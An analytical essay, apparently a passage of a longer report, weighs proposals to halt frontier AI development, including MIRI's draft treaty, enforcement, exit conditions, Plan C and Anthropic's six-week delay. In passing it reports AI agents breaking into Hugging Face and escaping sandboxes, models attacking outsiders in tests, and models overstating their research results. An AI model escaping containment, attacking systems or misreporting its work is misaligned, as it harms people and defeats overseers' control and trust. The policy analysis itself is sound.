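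The threefold rate is probably too high for a world under the treaty. Researchers achieved it while companies were spending more every year and testing ideas on ever larger models, and a ban on large runs would prevent many of those tests. If the rate fell to twofold a year, the limits would last about 6.6 years before the computing power needed for a run shrank by a factor of 100. MIRI thinks a halt might have to last decades, so a slower rate weakens the case for the research ban but doesn't remove it.

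The draft would restrict work on more efficient chips, training spread across many locations, and methods that would bring general AI closer to superintelligence or make it much cheaper to build. It would explicitly allow work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. PauseAI has suggested a milder restriction that would limit the publication of new training methods but not the research itself. That would slow the spread of ideas but do little to stop a company from using its own.

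The research ban would require officials to judge which ideas were dangerous, which counting chips or operations does not. This could be very difficult. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. He and his colleagues worked on it as alignment research, and it later helped turn language models into useful commercial products. An official classifying that work in 2017 might reasonably have either allowed or banned it.

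### An off switch

MIRI does not expect governments to sign the whole treaty soon, so it offers the off switch as a fallback. The switch has legal parts, such as the power to order a company to end a training run, and technical parts, such as knowing where the chips are and what they are being used for.

The three scenarios that MIRI's governance team rejected in 2025 help explain why it emphasizes this so much. Under light regulation, nobody could stop the race. An American national project would have to align its systems in a hurry, and could give the government enormous power if it succeeded. Mutual threats and sabotage could start a war by mistake, and would hold rivals back only as long as each could see what the other was building.

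If governments adopted the treaty's provisions for finding chips, monitoring factories and checking how data centres use their machines, but left out the ban on training, they would have most of an off switch without having begun a halt. MIRI's suggested route to the treaty starts similarly. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips and research at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after these steps.

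People who don't make a halt their main goal, such as MacAskill, can support these early steps. A government that only wants companies to follow known safety practices also needs to know who is training what. The off switch is therefore the part of MIRI's programme that depends least on its view of alignment.

The difficulty is that these stages might take too long. MIRI compares them to the way countries reached past arms control treaties, which was often slow. START I, a nuclear treaty that MIRI uses as a model for its inspections, took nine years from the start of talks in 1982 to signature. If Christiano is even roughly right about the next year, governments would need to move far faster than that. They might also build the switch, feel safer for having it, and keep putting off the decision to use it.

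### Enforcing a ban

A halt would replace the problem of not knowing how to make AI safe with the problem of getting everyone to stop. It needs no new safety standard, because everyone already knows how not to start a training run. But companies and governments would have to comply, and many of them would have strong reasons not to.

Policing chips may be easier than making AI safe, because an inspector can count chips without a theory of how AI systems form goals, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Checking the research ban would be harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, and propose monitoring compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protection. They take one idea from the end of the Cold War, when an international centre offered Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful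 work so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge.

Under the draft, a country accused of cheating would have five days to answer. If the Executive Council confirmed a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. Since the council acts unanimously, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The draft partly accounts for this by having both countries run independent checks, so that neither has to rely on the council's findings.

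As a last resort, the draft permits cyber or military attacks on a site where someone is trying to build superintelligence, which puts Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal into legal terms. The attackers would have to limit harm to bystanders, explain their reasons publicly and stop once the project stopped, and the council would review their actions. MIRI argues that frightened states might attack anyway, and that a treaty with inspections would give them other options first. That is plausible, but a state could also use the clause as a respectable excuse for an attack it wanted to make for other reasons.

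A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure that it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, from which MIRI borrows much, requires only three months. It is doubtful whether any of this would hold against a major power that had changed its mind, and Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to predict how well their enforcement measures would work. They think leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

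### How governments have responded

AI was a main subject when the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Aguirre's institute published an account of the week. On the Monday, a scientific panel backed by the UN warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, in his last address to world leaders as secretary-general, António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

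Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These measures would spread and improve known practices while leaving developers free to continue developing AI.

None of these responses halts AI development. The declaration on human control comes closest to MIRI's concern, but a government can sign it while believing its companies already control their systems. Trump's refusal matters more than the 22 signatures, because every version of the treaty needs the United States to join.

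Britain has chosen to emphasise defence. Its minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, responded to warnings of extinction by calling on countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Stronger defences would help against attacks like those of the summer, but Scher and colleagues think they would not be enough against more advanced AI, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, take far fewer resources to carry out than to prevent. Even where defenders could eventually win, attackers might have better tools for a while before anyone had secured critical systems.

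The campaigns have had more success with individual legislators. ControlAI counts more than 125 supporters among British lawmakers and more than 30 among Canadian ones, and has briefed over 400 lawmakers in four countries. The British supporters are a small minority of Parliament, whose two Houses have well over a thousand members. In December 2025 the *Guardian* described the British lawmakers' appeal as a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems, so some of the supporters may want much less than a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), ControlAI's founder urged governments not to wait for another warning like the summer's incidents.

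Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, wants Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to lead on global safeguards against losing control of AI. He adds that Britain would need the support of both the United States and China.

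## Would a halt produce the missing knowledge, and who would decide that it had?

If AI development stopped, researchers would still have to work out how to make superintelligence safe. MIRI wants a halt because it would give them time to do this, so its case depends partly on how much they could learn without more capable AI to study. It also depends on whether anyone could tell when they had learned enough.

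### Does alignment research need more capable models?

Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would make alignment research worse. Nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so researchers need to watch how a system behaves, correct it and look again. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought people could already align pretty well.

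Belrose expects a pause to bring another "winter" in alignment research, in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment can refute them. Belrose's evidence is the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and ran a few small experiments. MIRI has since admitted that its efforts in those years failed. Stuart Russell's research on "assistance games", in which an AI has to work out what a person wants while helping them, now seems mostly irrelevant to modern AI.

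This history is good evidence that theory alone achieved little. But a halt now wouldn't return researchers to 2019, because they could still study existing models. Those models are far more capable than GPT-4, and some attack outsiders during tests for reasons nobody fully understands. One of Belrose's readers pointed out that MIRI's failure doesn't show that newer methods will succeed. If alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks, both approaches could fail.

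Soares had answered part of this argument before Belrose made it. In *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, Rob Bensinger (2022) sets out Soares's view that researchers have plenty of AI systems to study, since their understanding already lags far behind what those systems can do. Soares wanted experiments as well as theory. He thought the field mainly lacked serial work, in which each step depends on the one before. More capable models help more with work that many people can do at the same time than with serial work.

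Bensinger reports in a footnote that Soares thinks researchers can't do all of the work before AGI exists and will need some trial and error with a working AGI. Soares wants them to reach that stage with a detailed plan that needs only moderate changes, because they would probably have a few years at most to finish the job. If he is right, a halt could produce much of the missing knowledge, but researchers would have to learn the rest after governments began to relax the halt.

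How long a halt would need to last depends on how much it slowed alignment research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in three years, and that research without newer models would go at a fifth of its normal speed. A halt would then need to last 15 years (3 ÷ 0.2) to produce as much knowledge as those three years would have. At half the normal speed, it would need to last six. Nobody has measured the slowdown, and a longer halt would not make up for an essential experiment that researchers couldn't do during it.

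More time doesn't guarantee progress either. Before MIRI changed its strategy, a staff member with ten years in the field wrote that they had learned how little intellectual progress a decade can bring. They also thought at the time that solving alignment was much more realistic than delaying AGI by fifty years.

### What researchers could still do

MIRI's draft agreement would still allow a good deal of research. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the agreement's limit. Researchers could keep running these models, testing their behaviour and trying to interpret their weights. They could also retrain them on a modest scale and train small new models without asking permission. The inspectorate could permit larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, including safety evaluations. Governments would direct money and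 talent towards alignment and the social problems that superintelligence might cause.

However, much alignment research consists of inventing new ways to train models. In any run large enough to need monitoring, developers could use only training methods on an approved list. A researcher with a new method for making models honest would have to try it on small models, or persuade officials that it wouldn't also make AI more capable. Belrose thinks progress in alignment is almost inseparable from progress in capabilities, and the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback supports that view. A member of the team behind the draft has admitted that the team doesn't yet have good answers about the details of the research restrictions.

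One critic of the draft thought these restrictions would badly slow alignment research. The critic wanted researchers to study the most capable models they could while taking minimal risks. A defender replied that a safety team short of computing power could ask the international body for more, and independent researchers could confirm the need. That might work well for a few large projects, but it would suit quick, speculative experiments less, because a researcher who has to apply for permission each time will try fewer ideas.

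### Having AI do the research

Some people would rather use more capable AI to produce the missing knowledge. Developers would keep improving AI only as far as they could control it, and use it to study alignment. This was the goal of OpenAI's disbanded superintelligence team and is a major focus of Anthropic's alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

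Scher and colleagues doubt that the first AGIs would be able to solve the alignment of superintelligence quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but would also do more damage if misaligned. The plan to use early AGIs for this work also requires either that they be aligned, so that they try to help, or that people can get useful work out of misaligned ones. The researchers think each of these is unlikely on the face of it, and that developers would struggle to be justifiably confident of either.

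Both sides can cite AI's record in 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

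AI can therefore find important ideas that experts have missed. The fictional AI that takes over the world in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could solve the Riemann hypothesis, but the real systems that helped solve it have not taken over the world. This slightly supports Kraus's hope that an AI could be good enough to do valuable research without being too dangerous to use.

AI has done much worse at open-ended research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

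Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is worrying if such systems might have to review alignment research.

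One likely reason for the difference is that a computer can check a proof. Developers can reward an AI for correct proofs as often as they like during training, and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. Mathematicians had also stated these problems exactly before any AI tried to solve them, which nobody has done for the alignment problem. A plan for aligning a superintelligence might convince every reviewer and fail only after someone had built the superintelligence. A deceptive AI would find it very hard to get a false step past Lean, but it might well get a bad argument past a tired researcher.

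Researchers can make some parts of alignment easier to check, for example by hiding a fault in a model and rewarding an AI for finding it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a more ambitious proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in which researchers would extract the algorithms a neural network has learned and prove that they meet safety requirements. An AI that is good at mathematics could help a lot with the proofs. But people would still have to extract the algorithms, which interpretability researchers can't yet do reliably, and write requirements that capture what they mean by safe.

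Epoch AI's results describe the models of 2026 and may soon be out of date. They are also partly reassuring for people who worry about the pace of AI, because a model that is bad at inventing training methods can't do much to speed up AI research. The draft restricts training much more than use, so researchers could keep using existing AI, including the systems that found these proofs, to work on alignment throughout a halt. The two plans differ on whether to build more capable assistants before people know how to trust them.

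### Making people smarter first

Soares and Yudkowsky would rather use a halt to make humans more intelligent and then leave alignment to them. One clear advantage over relying on AI is that an enhanced person would probably start out with ordinary human motives, whereas developers don't know how to instil chosen motives in an AI.

Many readers object that this would take too long. A child born in 2028 after genetic selection for intelligence would probably not be doing original research before about 2050. Running a person's brain as a computer program could be even further away. Scientists published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

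A critic of the draft agreement wrote that in a better world they would like to wait for enhanced humans, but doubted that an agreement would survive for thirty years. Such agreements had often broken down in war games played by the critic's group. War games reflect what the players already believe, but the worry is reasonable because even a small yearly risk adds up. An agreement with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have about an 86% chance of lasting five years and a 40% chance of lasting thirty.

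Enhancement would also bring risks. Smarter people could build superintelligence faster as well as make it safer, and some of them might want power for themselves. If a brain ran as a program, someone could copy it or speed it up, which would raise some of the same fears about control that AI does. The critic would keep human enhancement as a fallback in case controlled AI could not solve alignment, which seems better than making the whole plan depend on enhancement.

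### When would a halt end?

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems and broadly agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. Political leaders might add requirements about unemployment, concentrated power or stability between countries.

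A record of solved problems would be fairly easy to observe. But researchers would have solved those problems on weaker systems, and MIRI's main worry is that such successes won't carry over to a superintelligence. Agreement among experts is an odd test for MIRI to rely on, because Yudkowsky doubts that alignment researchers would recognise real progress.

The controls on misuse depend less on new knowledge, since governments and companies already know a lot about security. The monitored project may be the most useful of the four conditions because it could allow the trial and error that Soares thinks requires a working AGI. It would also mean resuming development before anyone knew everything they wanted to know.

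The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* sets only two conditions for ending a halt: a broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, so they would be judging the developers as well as their methods. MIRI's list doesn't require public support. The statement does, but it doesn't specify how much would be enough or whether people in every country would have a say.

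Any of these conditions could be too strict to meet. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) considers requiring companies to "prove" their systems safe. He doubts that they could do so within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without an incredible breakthrough in interpretability, because an AI might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. MIRI itself says that a halt that never ended would be a tragedy, so governments would probably have to accept strong evidence in place of proof at some point.

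### Who would decide?

Critics complain that MIRI's agreement has no real exit plan. Its articles on duration and amendment set no time limit and don't mention the suggested conditions for ending it. This is fairly normal for a treaty. Finke surveyed existing weapons and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending it entirely. But MIRI wants people to build superintelligence eventually, once scientists have had time to make it safe. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had no such aim for nuclear weapons, so how MIRI's agreement ends matters more.

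One defender of the draft replied that the international body it creates could decide once people had produced credible safety cases. The defender thought that more specific conditions would be artificial, because those people would know far more than anyone does today. This is a good answer about technical standards, since nobody can write a detailed test for a method that doesn't exist yet, but it is weaker on who should judge and by what vote, which governments could settle now.

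Under the draft, any amendment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first would be just the United States and China. All countries in the agreement could attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, but the council could ignore their recommendations. If the two governments disagreed about whether researchers had solved alignment, the ban would stay in place. This fits MIRI's view that lifting the ban too early would be a worse mistake than lifting it too late. It would also allow a government to prolong the ban for selfish reasons, for example because its own companies were behind.

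Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy any stated condition, whether or not that makes AI safer, and thinks others might try to keep the limits after AI has become safe. Belrose predicts that the question would turn into a culture war with almost no connection to the state of safety research.

Governments could ask a council of experts to decide, but they would have to agree on what to ask it. Finke suggests the council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might then reject its advice because they cared more about unemployment or were willing to accept more risk. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. That would be easier to check, but the list might leave out the problem that mattered most.

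Finke recommends that the initial limits last for a fixed period. Governments would found a new organisation at the start, and it would specify the conditions for safe development at the end. This would give the organisation time to learn before it had to set those conditions. Letting the limits expire with nothing to replace them would be riskier, because developers who expected this could spend the period preparing to race.

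Governments would probably also need to relax the limits gradually. Belrose calculates that if computer hardware kept doubling its performance for a given price every 2.5 years, as it has in the past, developers would get 16 times as much computing for their money after ten years. Ending a pause all at once could then cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities. MIRI's draft would reduce this problem by restricting research into better chips, though factories could keep making existing ones. If governments raised the limit in small steps, researchers could check after each one whether their methods still worked.

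### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once stopped some of their own research because they didn't know how dangerous it was. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. These included giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The committee feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease.

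In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under containment rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. Scher and colleagues note that the rules still prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, and they cite the conference as evidence that scientists may accept such limits voluntarily. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

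The moratorium ended before biologists knew how serious the danger was. They knew enough to contain the experiments, which they then used to learn more. In one, researchers took DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice, put it into bacteria, and exposed mice to the bacteria in a high-security laboratory. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. A halt to AI might end similarly, with a closely monitored project that gathers the remaining evidence.

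That would require knowing how to contain the AI, which is where the comparison is weakest. Biologists already had experience with dangerous microbes, and a weakened bacterium doesn't try to escape the laboratory. OpenAI's agents found ways out of their sandboxes, and a superintelligence would presumably be much better at it. Containing one would require some of the knowledge that the halt was meant to produce.

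The biologists also had a much easier political task. Relatively few laboratories did this work, many of them depended on public grants, and hardly any companies stood to lose money. The biologists could therefore arrange a voluntary stop within months and end it seven months later. AI companies have far more at stake, and many of the people best able to judge whether a halt should end would work for companies that would profit from ending it.

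Even at Asilomar, the scientists were largely making rules for their own research, and some people didn't want to leave the decision to them. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied the rules. The panel let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards.

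## What follows if no worldwide halt can be agreed?

A worldwide halt to AI needs both the American and the Chinese government, whereas the biologists of 1974 had to persuade relatively few laboratories. Neither government has offered to stop. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (July 2026) lists ten common criticisms of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an international slowdown. The first two are that America would never do it and that China would never do it.

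People who agree with those critics can still accept that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. If companies are going to develop it anyway, it matters who builds it first, how far ahead they are and what they do with the lead.

### Saving the lead for the last moment

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, sorts the options into two broad plans. Plan A is to work for a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, while researchers study alignment or ways to make people more intelligent. Plan C applies if that fails and the race continues. Under it, the companies that take alignment seriously try to stay ahead of the others. On the brink of superintelligence, they pause together for as long as their joint lead allows and "burn the lead" on alignment research. They then release a superintelligence, which they hope is aligned, just before a less careful company would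 have released its own.

The companies wait until the brink so that they can do alignment research with the most advanced AI available. Alexander calls this dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better plan for a world that can't get a global pause in time.

Alexander argues against a set of ideas he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He says its supporters think that safety-minded companies must stop even if the race will continue without them, that safety-minded employees should resign even from alignment jobs, and that a safety-minded country should restrict AI even if other countries don't. Alexander supports Plan A and thinks people were right to put more effort into it after 2023. But he thinks many of them now treat Plan C as discredited, and would ruin it for a tiny increase, or none, in the chance of a global pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s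 Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarizes Alexander as thinking that SURA even makes a global pause less likely.

Plan C requires researchers to learn how to make AI safe before the lead runs out, which in Alexander's examples takes two or six months. MIRI thinks alignment could take generations, so by that estimate a unilateral stop would give up very little.

Suppose, for illustration, that governments have a 10% chance of agreeing to a global pause, that a pause would turn out well 80% of the time, and that Plan C would turn out well 30% of the time. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 35% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3). If a careful company stops and this cuts Plan C's chance from 30% to 20%, the stop is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a global pause from 10% to at least 25%. Someone who thinks the stop would cut Plan C's chance from 3% to 2% would need the chance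 of a pause to rise only to about 11%. Two people could therefore agree on how much a unilateral stop would raise the chance of a pause and still disagree about whether a company should stop.

Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may well fail and that Plan C would then matter a great deal, which he considers Alexander's best point. He isn't convinced that alignment under Plan C is hopeless. But he thinks most of the disputed actions help both plans, though not equally, and that reasonable forms of SURA probably help even Plan C. He also thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

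### Would the companies really stop at the brink?

The pseudonymous critic CA23 (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026) thinks Anthropic is already following something like Plan C. CA23 expects the company to have less than a month of lead left, which is very little time for a problem nobody yet knows how to solve.

The companies might also choose to keep going rather than use the lead to stop. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, points out that their chief executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction and then sped up. Anthropic and OpenAI also released more capable models within weeks of the September 2026 calls for a slowdown. But a company that meant to follow Plan C would have behaved in much the same way, because under that plan careful companies go fast until the brink. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a company's conduct today whether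 it will stop later.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to take the decision about halting away from companies. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of their book's supplement, they write that a plan that fails if Sam Altman or the head of Google refuses is no plan at all. This is a good reason to prefer a halt that governments enforce, but it is a weaker objection to Plan C, which Alexander offers for a world where governments have already failed to enforce one.

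Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) argues that it amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, since in both cases people who think they are the good guys rush to build a dangerous technology before the bad guys can. He points out that Alexander's own earlier writing favored methods that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin puts racing in the second group, because every company can tell itself that it is the careful one.

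In a reply partly quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says that he too prefers bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He acknowledges some risk that those companies would fail to agree on one.

### A unilateral pause with a way back

Irving thinks Alexander is attacking a weak version of the unilateral pause, and that Alexander admits this far into his post. Irving defends a pause that ends if nobody follows. Under that pause, the company would lose some of its lead but keep the researchers and the income that Plan C needs.

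A company might instead promise to stop if its rivals do, but Irving doubts that this would be easier to agree to. To keep such a promise, managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors were doing and how they would respond, which companies seldom do. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, then adapt the definition as others join.

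This is a good practical point, but Irving's pause only postpones the difficulty. The company still has to decide when to resume, and it would be unclear whether a rival that cancelled its largest training run but continued its small experiments counts as having followed.

*A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because nobody knew how to make its product safe, governments would have to take notice and other companies might follow. That might happen, but no frontier company has tried it, and if it didn't, the closure would be nearly impossible to reverse. A temporary pause would be a smaller sacrifice and therefore probably less persuasive.

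In an earlier exchange, David Manheim wrote that a company or country that announced a halt alone would not be credible without assurances, and would give an advantage to "the least responsible actors". In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger wrote that he thought "not credible" was too strong. He called even a voluntary, temporary moratorium an obviously good idea, but thought it would not improve humanity's odds much by itself.

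### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on new abilities.

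Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The gain is small because Anthropic is continuing its research and its competitors haven't stopped training.

The estimate suggests that a short stop by one company gives the world almost no extra time. It doesn't measure what Anthropic's staff achieve in the six weeks, which could matter more than the 2 or 3 days if they fix a serious security weakness. It is also a weak test of Irving's proposal, because Anthropic set an earliest restart date that doesn't depend on what other companies do, so those companies have little reason to respond.

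Someone who favours Plan C could support or oppose the delay. If CA23 is right about the size of Anthropic's lead, six weeks is longer than the whole lead, though Anthropic will lose less than six weeks because its smaller research continues. Plan C would also have the company save its lead for the brink, when alignment research should be most productive. But a company can't put off security until then, because a thief who copied the weights would wipe out the lead.

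Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, likes Amodei's idea of a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor, but would require the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days first. He thinks that if the rule covered the whole industry, developers could learn much more about alignment from each generation of models. Anthropic currently holds back new models, and under this rule it couldn't use them to build better ones. The rule would do little to reassure MIRI, because 90 days of public use would only show how a model behaves while people can still switch it off.

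### Countries that refuse to join

*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an invented dialogue on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of people who object to a pause that includes China by saying China would race ahead. The pause's supporter keeps explaining that the US and China would both stop training new models, while people in both countries could keep using existing ones. The supporter would rather discuss whether China might refuse, or agree and then cheat.

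Other countries could refuse too. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that this is a serious problem, because a single reckless project could make everyone else's restraint pointless. Countries outside the agreement could cause trouble even if they had no plans to build superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor them. Companies could move forbidden research there, and so few people can advance frontier AI that a handful of emigrants might make a difference. Firms exempt from the rules could also undercut regulated firms, which would then have a reason to lobby against joining.

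The team's main answer is that outsiders wouldn't have the chips. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control the design and manufacture of AI chips, the machines that make them and the specialised memory they need. Outsiders couldn't rent computing power either, because members would gather their chips into monitored clusters and check what all users, including those connecting from abroad, were doing with them.

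Countries that joined the coalition would get access to its computers for approved uses, and poorer members would get help paying for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose their supply of chips, and members might ban their AI services. Researchers who moved abroad to do forbidden work would risk arrest. If a project went ahead anyway, members would start with sanctions, then try cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable the hardware.

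The team's historical examples are North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and faced crippling sanctions, and Iran, whose nuclear programme other countries have repeatedly sabotaged. North Korea still got the bomb. The treaty can count as a success despite a few failures, but MIRI thinks one misaligned superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone. A chip embargo might work better than a nuclear one, because North Korea could produce its own plutonium, while no country can yet make the most advanced chips alone.

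The team also expects outsiders' existing chips to wear out and become obsolete, but this may help less than it hopes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a thousandth of the computing power it needs and loses a tenth of its chips each year. If its researchers kept up the threefold yearly improvement in training methods that Scher and colleagues assume, what its chips could achieve would multiply by 2.7 each year (3 × 0.9), and the country would close the gap in about seven years. If methods improved by only 50% a year, it would need about 23. The team accepts that better methods might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage, but thinks this would take a country with few chips many years. That may not be long enough, since a halt might have to last for decades.

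All of this depends on both the United States and China being in the coalition. The team's plan would work fairly well if a small country refused to join, but it includes nothing comparable for a refusal by the United States or China.

### The dangers of a halt that works

Some critics are more worried that a halt would succeed. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, the lawyer Preston Byrne (2026) describes what Yudkowsky wants as "global techno-communism", with more government control over speech and publication than any Western society has seen. He sees no evidence that AI will destroy humanity, or that total state control would be the right response to such a risk. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose fears that enforcing a worldwide pause would make a permanent global tyranny more likely.

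"Total state control" exaggerates what MIRI proposes, since its draft would leave almost every household alone and let people keep their chatbots. The complaint about speech is more accurate, because the draft would make it illegal to teach, publish or fund banned research. The US government tried something similar with nuclear secrets in 1979, when it got a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after other people had published much the same information. Ideas about training AI are already far more widely known than bomb designs were.

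Scher and colleagues think the AI race carries a greater risk of tyranny than a halt does. That is plausible for the first years of a halt, but less so later if training methods kept improving despite the research ban, because enforcing the halt would then require more surveillance the longer it lasted.

Another fear is that AI development would never restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress has come mostly from rising investment, which depends on market sentiment. If a pause broke the momentum, investors would leave, and progress would come only from slow improvements in computer hardware. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

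Investors abandoned AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and the field recovered both times. A legal halt can last longer than a loss of investment. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett divides past moratoria into those that ended quickly, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and the 2014 pause on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and those that governments later turned into indefinite bans. He thinks campaigning for a general pause makes an indefinite one more likely, and that this would probably do more harm than good.

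California's law on nuclear power is a particularly close parallel because it has an exit condition. In 1976 the state barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. Almost fifty years later, nobody had met the condition and the ban was still in force. But California could buy electricity from elsewhere and burn gas, so it never badly needed to lift the ban. Governments would have a strong reason to revisit a halt on AI, because nothing else would offer what a safe superintelligence might.

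Grace relies on that reason when she argues that stopping too little is by far the greater danger. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who doesn't want help putting out the flames, in case they never get warm again. She also suspects them of wanting to make a decision themselves that later generations could make just as well. She expects badly designed rules would mostly just slow AI down by accident.

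Her comparison works well if the fire is obvious. Byrne and wolajacy don't think it is. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% or less, a long delay has a serious downside. Amodei has written that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. MIRI's draft would avoid some of the delay by allowing narrow medical AI, but nobody knows how many of the cures would need more general systems.

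### Can campaigners ask for both?

Even if governments never agree to a halt, they might require companies to take the safety measures that are already known. People who want a halt could support such laws too, and in the invented example comparing the two campaigns, asking for both usually did best. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) began on different sides of a related question and convinced each other on many points.

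Modest rules could mislead people into thinking the problem was under control. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports that a company that adopted all of the industry's best practices would score only 59% with SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how well AI companies manage risk. A politician could truthfully say that such a company did everything the industry knew how to do, and voters might not ask what was still missing.

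Limited agreements have sometimes led to stricter ones and sometimes taken their place. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and within three years its members had agreed to phase those chemicals out completely. But after a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, public alarm about radioactive fallout faded and the nuclear powers carried on testing underground. A treaty banning all tests didn't open for signature until 1996 and still hasn't come into force.

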